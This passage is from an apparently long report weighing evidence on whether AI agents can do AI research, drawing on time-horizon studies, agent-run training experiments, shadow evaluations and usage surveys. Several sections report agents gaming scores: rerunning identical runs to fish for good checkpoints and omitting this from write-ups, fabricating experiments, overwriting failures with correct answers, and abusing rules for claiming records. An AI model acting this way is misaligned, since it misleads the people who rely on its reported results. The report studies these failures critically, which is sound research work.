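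The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all human times equally wouldn't change it. If every time is half what it should be, horizons of 3, 6 and 12 hours become 6, 12 and 24, and the number of doublings is the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the long tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical expert, and horizons have been growing faster than METR's figures indicate.

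The choice of tasks matters more to the trend. When METR moved to the January test set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This was partly because the estimated horizons of two older versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

Difficulty also rises unevenly with the time a task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7's was about an hour, so much of the rise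 between those two models was within this easier range. The later rise from one hour to 27 was entirely above it.

### Prime Intellect's 153 runs

A time horizon averages over many tasks, most of them far shorter than a research project. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI, instead tested 18 models on a single problem in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026). There were 153 runs in total, and some lasted more than a week.

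The problem resembles the invented project about the order of training texts. An agent has to find a recipe that trains a small language model, with 124 million adjustable numbers, in as few steps as possible. In each step the model reads a batch of text, and a procedure called the optimiser adjusts those numbers. Training is finished when the model's average prediction error on unseen text, its validation loss, falls below 3.28. Enthusiasts already compete publicly on this problem. Prime Intellect's starting recipe needs 3,290 steps, and the best human entry, which the competition's organisers hadn't yet accepted, needs 2,600.

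Each agent received the starting code, a rulebook, eight high-end chips and an instruction to keep going and never ask for input. It had no internet access. To claim a record, it had to run its training recipe eight times from fixed random starting points, and the average result had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. A program the agent couldn't edit checked the claim.

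These are the best results for six of the models:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps overall | Agent time (days) | Gap to human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
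| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

About half of Fable 5's improvement came after the first day. This differs from RE-Bench, where extra time helped people far more than agents.

The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. Two runs of the same model typically end up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so Fable 5's 35-step lead over Opus 5 at that point could easily be chance. Its larger lead at the end came from a run three times as long. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising, so these runs are better than typical. The gap between the top two and the weaker models is much more certain, and it holds whether the budget is set in hours, experiments or words of output.

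None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes all resembled published ones: rescaling the optimiser's updates, limiting how large or small they can be, keeping the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the trained model's weights over the last part of training. Nearly every model tested found these ideas. Since those models had been trained on a great deal of published research, it is hard to say how much of this was recall.

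The models differed more in how they ran their experiments. Weaker models would drop a whole family of ideas after one bad run, and Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models reran experiments with borderline results and retried failed ideas when the recipe changed. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful individually but useful together. Kimi K3 removed two parts of an earlier record after another change had made them useless.

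Prime Intellect's rulebook also gave a slightly high estimate of the random variation between runs. Agents in 62 of about 100 runs measured the variation themselves, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. In 42, the agent also discovered that repeating a run from the same starting point gives a slightly different result, because the chips aren't perfectly consistent. This variation is much smaller than the variation between starting points, so an agent that knew about it could compare two recipes from the same starting point and detect smaller differences with the same amount of compute.

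Some agents tried to save chip time by building small simulations first. Kimi K3 used one to tune part of the optimiser until it looked nearly perfect in the simulation, but in real training the tuned version did slightly worse than the standard settings.

The agents closed 82% of the gap to the human record, but they and the human entrants worked under different conditions. The entrants could build on each other's work, while the agents had to start from the baseline. But the agents knew that a better recipe existed, unlike the people who found it. The score also counts steps regardless of how long each one takes. Prime Intellect itself has no strong conviction that methods from such contests would be useful in training large models.

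Agents did much worse in a similar test. Prime Intellect reports that the company Intology gave agents about 2.7 days on eight chips, also without internet access, and they reproduced less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months. The difference could come from the models, the time allowed or the version of the problem. The 82% figure is the best result on one problem, so it is a poor guide to how much human research progress agents can reproduce in general.

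### Weak teachers and strong students

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, where a small, weak model acts as the teacher of a larger, stronger one. The goal is to make the stronger model better than its teacher, even though the teacher's answers are often wrong. Researchers study this as a small-scale version of a problem with human supervision. As AI systems become more capable than the people supervising them, those people may have to train systems whose answers they can't fully judge.

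Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by the "performance gap recovered":

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and a student trained by the teacher reaches 65%, the method has recovered 0.25 of the gap.

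Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task that involved judging which chatbot replies people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. The agents proposed the ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and posted their findings to a shared forum. Computing and model use cost about $18,000.

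The comparison with people is uneven, though. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning older methods, while the agents could invent new ones. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's later work, gives a rate of $150 an hour for human researchers, which puts the cost of the two people at about $17,000. So the agents got much further for a similar sum, but we can't tell from the study what people would have achieved with 800 hours and the freedom to try anything.

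The agents could also submit unlimited answers to the scoring program, which makes it easy to find a method that suits one particular test. Wen and colleagues therefore tried the top two methods on new kinds of data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about twice the human baseline for coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding.

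Anthropic then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using its real training systems, and found no statistically significant improvement. This was the agents' most effective method according to the shorter account, but Wen and colleagues report in the fuller one that it had scored 0.78, well below the best. They suspect their own adaptation was at fault, since they tried only one simple way of getting judgements out of the larger model. One failed attempt isn't strong evidence against the agents' ideas, but there is no evidence yet that any of them helps in a model people use.

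### What people supplied

This is the project in which Anthropic says direction-setting was the "only meaningful role" for people. Anthropic describes it with the same scores, hours and costs. Just before the remark, it acknowledges that people also chose the problem and created the scoring rubric, so "direction-setting" has to include both of those tasks.

People chose a question that Anthropic calls "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success. They picked two models that differed enough in ability to leave a gap worth closing and were small enough that each training run took less than two hours. They assembled the datasets, wrote the scoring program, provided working code for the older methods and built the forum. Afterwards, they inspected the results and disqualified entries that had raised the score without solving the problem.

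They also gave each agent a different, vague starting direction, such as using tools for examining a model's internal workings or thinking about giving some training examples more weight. Without these directions, the nine agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score, which is less than 0.7, compared with 0.97 with the directions. A few sentences from people apparently made a large difference, although each condition was tested with only one team of nine agents.

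More guidance made the agents do worse. When Wen and colleagues told them to plan, then code, then test, the agents went straight from an untested idea to a full experiment. Without a prescribed workflow, they tended to run a quick check first. Giving them a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also worked badly, because the ideas clustered around a few themes and many that sounded principled didn't work. People helped by starting the agents in different directions and then letting them work on their own.

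Anthropic has since used a similar setup on other problems. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* describes an August 2026 study in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training recipes to correct flaws in other models, such as flattery and deception. The cost was about $4 per agent-hour, excluding the chips used for training. The April study's figure of $22 per hour included them.

### Turning a question into a score

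In all these studies, people had chosen a numerical measure of the aim before any agent began, and agents could then do much of the work. In the invented project about the order of training texts, somebody would still have had to choose the question and the 5% standard.

Producing a score that can be trusted takes considerable work. Wen and colleagues balanced their coding data so that an agent couldn't guess the answer from a question's difficulty, but agents still found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted. Prime Intellect set strict rules for claiming a record because agents in earlier runs had abused looser ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

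The tests above don't measure whether agents could take over that job too. METR's November update included a small test of this. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of them useful. The test covered one kind of task, and the judges had exacting standards, but it comes much closer to measuring that ability than another hour on the time horizon does.

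The skill of choosing a question may also improve more slowly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by rewarding answers that a program marks correct. Choosing a question is much harder to train this way, because nobody has a program that can grade the choice.

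## Tests on open-ended research questions

Most research questions have no scoring program, so someone has to read an agent's answer and judge its quality. In some tests, the judges are experts who have already answered the same question. Other tests compare the agent's work with a discovery it has never seen, or submit that work for peer review.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced the shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's own authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

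The team, which includes researchers from Princeton University and the UK AI Security Institute, used two submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was about whether a language model's persona, its stable pattern of behaviour, breaks down into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models get worse without warning when new data stop resembling the old, and the agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly.

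In both cases, people had already chosen the question and written down what a good answer should contain, so the tests cover everything from design onwards but not the choice of question.

Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 of model use, credit for renting chips, and access to the open web. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8 through OpenClaw, a scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it working). It could request reviews from a second agent that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. People intervened to grant the extension, fix a bug in OpenClaw, and ask for a more readable draft.

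The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | Alarm for table models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did much better at the practical work. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers, all without help. In a survey before the results were known, nine of eleven coauthors had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%, so the rejections were less surprising.

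The graders also noted strengths. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. The persona agent found that a model can learn the style of harmful answers without starting to behave harmfully, which its grader considered unexpected.

### The five failure modes

The team spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. One was poor judgement about what good research requires. The persona agent picked five traits by hand, among them "formal" and "cheerful". It trained the model on text full of words typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting such words. David Africa, a co-author, pointed out that a model that had merely picked up the vocabulary would score well.

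The agents also responded uncreatively to criticism, mostly by adding caveats and shrinking their claims. Africa noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later.

The agents also didn't start again when an approach had failed. The agent working on the alarm considered and rejected six approaches within the first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of looking for a seventh approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the required kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap".

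The fourth failure was poor awareness of time and money. Both agents left more than half their model budget unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. An agent can reread and rewrite a paper hundreds of times in seven hours. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents underestimate how much they can do in that time because they learn from human data, in which seven hours is not long.

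Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. The persona agent budgeted 42 hours for exploring different ideas but settled on one after five hours. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Some of these failures matter much more than others. A short script could enforce the page limit. Rejecting ideas too quickly is much more damaging, because the agents began with their most ambitious idea and tested it on small or artificial datasets. If such a test detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that gives up after one negative result discards 70% of its good ideas. A larger budget wouldn't help, because the agents didn't use all of the budget they had.

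To check that the problem wasn't specific to one model, the team gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex instead of OpenClaw. Unlike the first agent, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and had almost nothing left for writing. It found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, while the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But it ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

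### A small sample and a known position

These results come from two questions and five runs, two of which were pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to compare them with, which could have biased them toward papers that agreed with those answers. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists, mostly outside computing, rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers and gave higher marks to ideas that resembled theirs.

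It probably didn't decide the result here, though. The agents began with ideas much like the graders' own, and graders could object to problems such as the circular word count without preferring another approach.

Members of the core team are known for arguing that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves into runaway superintelligence any time soon, and they acknowledge that this view could affect the design of the tests and the reading of the logs. They recruited coauthors with other views, collected predictions in advance, and released the reviews and much of the raw material. Two of the members, Kapoor and Narayanan, add in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they would like "adversarial collaborators" in future rounds.

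The coauthors still disagree about what went wrong. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame faulty reasoning or "epistemic lock-in" (getting stuck on an early conclusion). The diagnosis matters because, if the problem is lock-in, a new agent with no memory of the failed attempts might do better. The agents could have started such agents themselves but rarely did.

The scaffold may be partly to blame. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the alarm run and five in the persona run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. The team had earlier asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold using logs from the pilots, but it made the kind of mistake it was meant to fix, basing sweeping changes on single examples.

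The lack of a human comparison may matter more than any of this, because nobody gave a researcher six days and the same budget. The original researchers took months and used far more chip time, and a good graduate student's six-day paper might well have failed too. The agents also had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had found nothing, which gave them a reason to present a few failed experiments as a major negative result.

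### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval lets agents choose which idea to pursue but scores the outcome numerically. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first version, in which agents had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage after pretraining that shapes a model's behaviour. The test compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method invented by people in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

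Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat. The result is the share of SDPO's gain that the agent's method achieved:

share of gain = (agent's method − existing method) ÷ (SDPO − existing method)

For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent's method that scored 53.5 would achieve 35% of the gain. Sol reached that share on a generous reading. But its method also made training much slower, and a slower method has an unfair advantage if it gets more time. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's method, the share fell to 15%, or a score of 51.5 in the example. Even that part seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

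Both agents nevertheless reported success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, which makes a useless method look good. The best of ten identical runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean through luck alone. The agents' transcripts show that they recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also explained at length mechanisms that did little, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

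The agents in the shadow evaluations were more honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments in their papers. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. One possible reason for the difference is that InnovationEval set a numerical target, which an agent can reach by luck if it tries often enough. In the shadow evaluations, retrying would have done little to help a paper whose reviewers objected to its whole design.

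Before Epoch AI published its results, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch AI could no longer test whether these models would invent the method, but it could test whether they could make a known method work. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model with a partial version of SDPO, which it didn't credit, but still fell short of the original result. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO and dropped it after several negative experiments. Fable 5 also failed to match the published result when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

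Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as having them. This is compatible with the shadow evaluations, in which the engineering was the part that went well, because "engineering" covers two skills. An agent can write code that runs and keep a cluster working without knowing whether a disappointing result comes from a bad idea, wrong settings or a bug. Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that people had already shown to work. The agent in the alarm run may have done the same with some of its six approaches, but in that case nobody knew the right answer in advance.

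InnovationEval covers only one technique, and Epoch AI picked a paper that reported a clear gain. Many human post-training projects presumably produce nothing worth publishing, so a single agent run will look worse against a known success than against a typical human attempt. Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their main test because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If Epoch AI used the same limited version, the restriction may partly explain Fable 5's failure, but it can't explain the result for Sol, which is an OpenAI model.

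### 936 agents on a shared server

The largest experiment of this kind used far more agents and controlled them much less. For twelve weeks in 2026, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace, and produced 936 studies. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for research papers, led the project. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes it. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the agents' experiments trained or examined language models small enough for other agents to repeat the work.

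People supplied the hardware, the budgets and the research topics. In principle they left all the coding, debugging and editing to the agents.

The agents were good at checking each other when they could run the code. Agent-run audits recomputed the main findings of studies from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. One laboratory founded a journal with an agent as its editor. When the referees stopped working during a credit outage, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious mismatch between the code and the claims in each. One script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the test, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

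Referees that read only the text were much worse, and close to useless as a filter. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts (69%), but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions (63%), because those versions openly discussed the limitation.

The referees were also poor at ranking their objections. A guest editor turned 276 of their criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. About half of the "major" criticisms overturned a paper's main conclusion, but so did a fifth of the "minor" ones. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations similarly listed fatal faults among many trivial ones, and the agents gave both kinds about equal weight.

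Interpretation was worse than either. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. Nguyen made a similar complaint about the alarm paper. Two shadow evaluations could have happened to examine two unusually bad runs, but chance is unlikely to explain the same kind of error in about 375 abstracts.

Ahmad and colleagues judged novelty in two ways, with very different results. First, two Gemini models compared 202 agent studies with matched human preprints, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored about 2 points higher for experimental rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans'. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory,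 which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

Those ratings deserve little weight anyway, because the two Gemini judges worked only from text. The project also tested 21 set-ups in which an AI model judged papers from their text alone, and all of them failed a simple check that used word-scrambled text.

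The second comparison examined the contents of 125 agent studies and 166 human papers from major conferences, all on continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Some 76% of the human papers proposed a fix and beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. In most of their studies, the agents only diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves.

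That gap is large, but some of it comes from the choice of human papers. Conferences select for novelty and for methods that outperform existing ones, while the agents' studies went through no comparable selection. The agents had also adopted a norm of giving negative results the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of their studies reported support for the main hypothesis. That norm is admirable, but it also produces fewer new methods. A fair comparison would include every human project on continual learning from the same period, though nobody can collect the abandoned ones.

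The community's size didn't make it more inventive either. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an approach that scored well early. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study had converged in much the same way.

### Agents' papers in peer review

Peer review seems the obvious test, since human researchers use it to judge each other's work. *The AI Scientist* (2024) described an early system that generated ideas, ran experiments, wrote papers and reviewed them automatically. Three manuscripts by its successor, AI Scientist-v2, went through double-blind review at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

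This was a real achievement for a system that is now more than a year old, but it is weaker evidence of autonomy than it seems. Workshops usually have a lower bar than the main conference. Fujimura (2026) notes in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* that people also chose the research area for such demonstrations and selected which outputs to show.

Selection matters because reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also generate papers cheaply. If reviewers would accept one in four of a system's papers, a developer has a 58% chance of at least one acceptance after submitting three papers and a 94% chance after submitting ten. An acceptance therefore means little unless the developer also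 discloses every rejection and every paper it did not submit.

Fujimura dealt with this by reporting every run. Five times in a row, an agent chose its own question, did the research on a laptop and revised its paper, with no human input on the research. Four of the runs were pre-registered, meaning the plan was fixed and public before they began. AI reviewers rated all five papers at or near workshop level. This is useful evidence that agents can decide what to study and still finish, but the AI reviewers judged quality by reading only the papers.

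The same difficulty affects *ScientistTwo* (2026), which tested an automated research system on 107 problems from leading machine-learning conferences, using Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. Its main scores came from two AI reviewers. One was also used to refine the system's drafts, so a high score from it partly measures how well the system fitted its drafts to that reviewer's scoring. The other, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was not used in development, but it was the most lenient tool in the shadow evaluations, where it recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected. Evans also found only weak agreement between AI judges and experts.

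Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026) describes a test in which nine agents worked on open questions from US national laboratories. None of their 135 papers met all of the experts' requirements, though GPT-6 Astra did best. An integrity check failed 114 of the papers, and several agents reported experiments that had never taken place. Such experiments can look convincing in a finished paper, and readers will only find out if they ask for the code and output files. The article is an AI-written summary of a report in The Decoder and was published without prior human review, so its exact figures may be unreliable.

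### Whether judgement is catching up

The failures recur across companies and test designs, which may mean that agents can carry out research tasks but lack research judgement for some fundamental reason. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI gave up on ideas too early, and hundreds of agents on the shared server treated missing evidence as proof. Judgement is also harder to train than coding, because no program can grade it.

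But people recently had similar doubts about execution. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code that attempted four research ideas. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, and the agents tended to declare success despite obvious failures. The fourth produced a paper that appeared at Agents4Science 2025, a venue for research by AI agents. By mid-2026, the agents in the shadow evaluations could complete every engineering step. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but the main difficulty seems to have moved from running experiments to interpreting them.

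There are also signs that judgement improves with better models. In pilot runs of the shadow evaluations, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning and skimmed the literature. With extended reasoning on, it reviewed the literature properly and wrote better, but it still failed. In Prime Intellect's runs, stronger models retried failed ideas that weaker ones abandoned, which is very close to the skill the agent in the alarm run lacked.

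Researchers may also be able to train a model's judgement directly. Evans trained a small open model on scientists' ratings of research ideas. The model predicted those ratings up to 27% better than leading models and was nearly as consistent as human peer reviewers. But the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be right than whether it was new. An agent trained to satisfy them would probably propose sensible, familiar projects, which agents already do fairly well. Predicting a scientist's opinion of an idea is also easier than predicting whether the idea will work.

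The second reading, that judgement is behind execution but improving, seems more likely, though nobody has measured how fast it is improving. The rate is hard to measure because once the human answer to a question is public, it enters the training data of later models, as happened with SDPO. Each new generation of models therefore needs a new question, which may be easier or harder than the last. The shadow evaluations tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger models have since appeared, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. InnovationEval has retested those two, but the results can't show whether they could have invented SDPO. The Princeton team plans to repeat its evaluations with Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers.

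It's also unclear how much AI companies need agents that can do open-ended research. Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick progress wherever success is easy to verify, such as in making existing systems more efficient, but doubt that this alone would lead to explosive progress. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If most of the gains in a new model come from tuning against clear scores, agents could do most of the valuable work even if NeurIPS would reject their papers.

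## Usage logs and surveys of scientists and programmers

In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published studies of how scientists and programmers outside the companies divide work with AI. The studies cover far more people than any laboratory employs, but most of these people don't study AI, and many use a chatbot rather than an agent. Some of the studies record who proposed the question and who made the decisions, the person or the AI, which counts of code and running time don't measure.

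### What scientists ask ChatGPT to do

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed messages from 1,819 academic scientists in an OpenAI programme that gives researchers free access to its models. The scientists sent 580,186 scientific messages between August 20 and September 22, or about 319 each, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). A classifier sorted the messages by activity, and the research team saw only its labels. This protected the scientists' privacy, but critics pointed out in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, that nobody could check the labels by hand.

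Reading and learning made up 27.7% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication another 26.9%. Requests for AI to carry out a whole research project by itself made up 0.4%, or roughly one message per scientist every five weeks.

Counting messages overstates the share of activities that involve a lot of back and forth. A scientist polishing an abstract might send ten requests in half an hour, while a single request to Codex can start a task that runs all afternoon. The 0.4% of messages could therefore account for much more than 0.4% of the work the AI did.

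About 68% of the scientists used AI to explore or refine research ideas. A scientist needed to send only three such messages to be counted, about 1% of the average total, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), another Chinese summary.

The same summary shows that scientists supplied the starting point about three times as often as the AI did. In about 35% of these messages, the scientist brought a specific question and wanted help with it. In 36% the scientist asked for improvements to an existing idea, and in 23% asked the AI to propose a question. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often ask AI what to investigate while they are still looking for a direction, but usually supply the question themselves once they are developing a specific one.

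The logs don't record what happened to the proposals. A scientist could reject twenty suggestions and then spend two years on the twenty-first. Liao told reporters that nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers. Without that figure, one can't say how much of the deciding is done by AI.

Scientists followed up on 31.8% of requests on average. A request counted as followed up if the scientist's next message on a scientific task, in the same conversation and within a week, asked for clarification, checking or revision. The rate was 38% for writing and 34% for research software. For the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when the request needed more expertise.

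The share of output that scientists check could be higher or lower than a third, because someone who runs the code, sees that it is wrong and fixes it by hand leaves no message, while "make this shorter" counts as a follow-up. The accompanying survey suggests that checking takes real effort, since 45.4% of respondents named the time they spend checking and correcting output as a difficulty, more than named any other.

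### Where use and working time differ

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) reports on about 207,000 research sessions from August and September. Anthropic also estimated how researchers spend their time in order to interpret these sessions. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

| Activity | Share of researchers' time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
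|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Scientists use AI more for data analysis, and much less for developing ideas and gathering data, than the time they spend on each would suggest. Yet the 528 scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked ideas as most important to their results, followed by data gathering.

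Gathering data often involves physical work, which helps explain its low share. The low share for ideas is harder to interpret. Anthropic suggests that some scientists prefer to come up with their own ideas or think AI is bad at this, but also that people may develop ideas in sessions the classifier labelled as something else.

This can be consistent with OpenAI's 68%. If every scientist had 50 sessions and devoted two of them to ideas, ideas would make up only 4% of sessions, but 100% of scientists would have used AI for them. Both studies are compatible with AI having a small but widespread part in choosing questions.

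### Seven hours a week

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific AI models, and a survey of over 600 scientists. Nearly half of those surveyed used AI every day. On average they reported saving just under seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

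OpenAI's respondents estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would have taken 1.9 times as long without AI. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week implies only about 1.2 times as long (47 ÷ 40). Both estimates could be right if the 1.9 applies only to the work scientists do with AI. For example, someone who uses AI for eight hours a week, on work that would otherwise take fifteen, saves seven.

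As with any estimate of human hours replaced, some of the research done in the saved time would not otherwise have been done, and not all of it gets finished. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent verifying AI output, and a shift toward safer questions. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and validation. AI researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but they may well have to wait for chips to test their ideas, which would also create a backlog.

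### Who decides in a coding session

Programmers' use of agents is closer to the work done inside an AI company. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and Claude took around ten actions in response to each, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command.

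Anthropic had a classifier list every meaningful decision in a session and label each one as planning or execution. Planning covers what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution covers which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. In the invented project about the order of training texts, requiring a 5% saving in computing is planning, and choosing a programming language for the sorter is execution. The classifier then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude.

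People made about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions. Anthropic sums this up as people deciding what to build and Claude deciding how, which is broadly right. But Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions, which can include what counts as done, so it sometimes helped set the standard for its own work.

The split also depends on which decisions the classifier detects. In the invented project, the sorter silently discarded the longest texts. That changed what the experiment tested, but nobody discussed it, so a classifier could easily miss it. Suppose the classifier lists ten planning decisions and attributes seven to the user. If the agent made five more that nobody mentioned, the user's true share is 47%, not 70%. Each decision also counts equally, whether it concerns the project's purpose or a minor feature.

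#### What expertise changes

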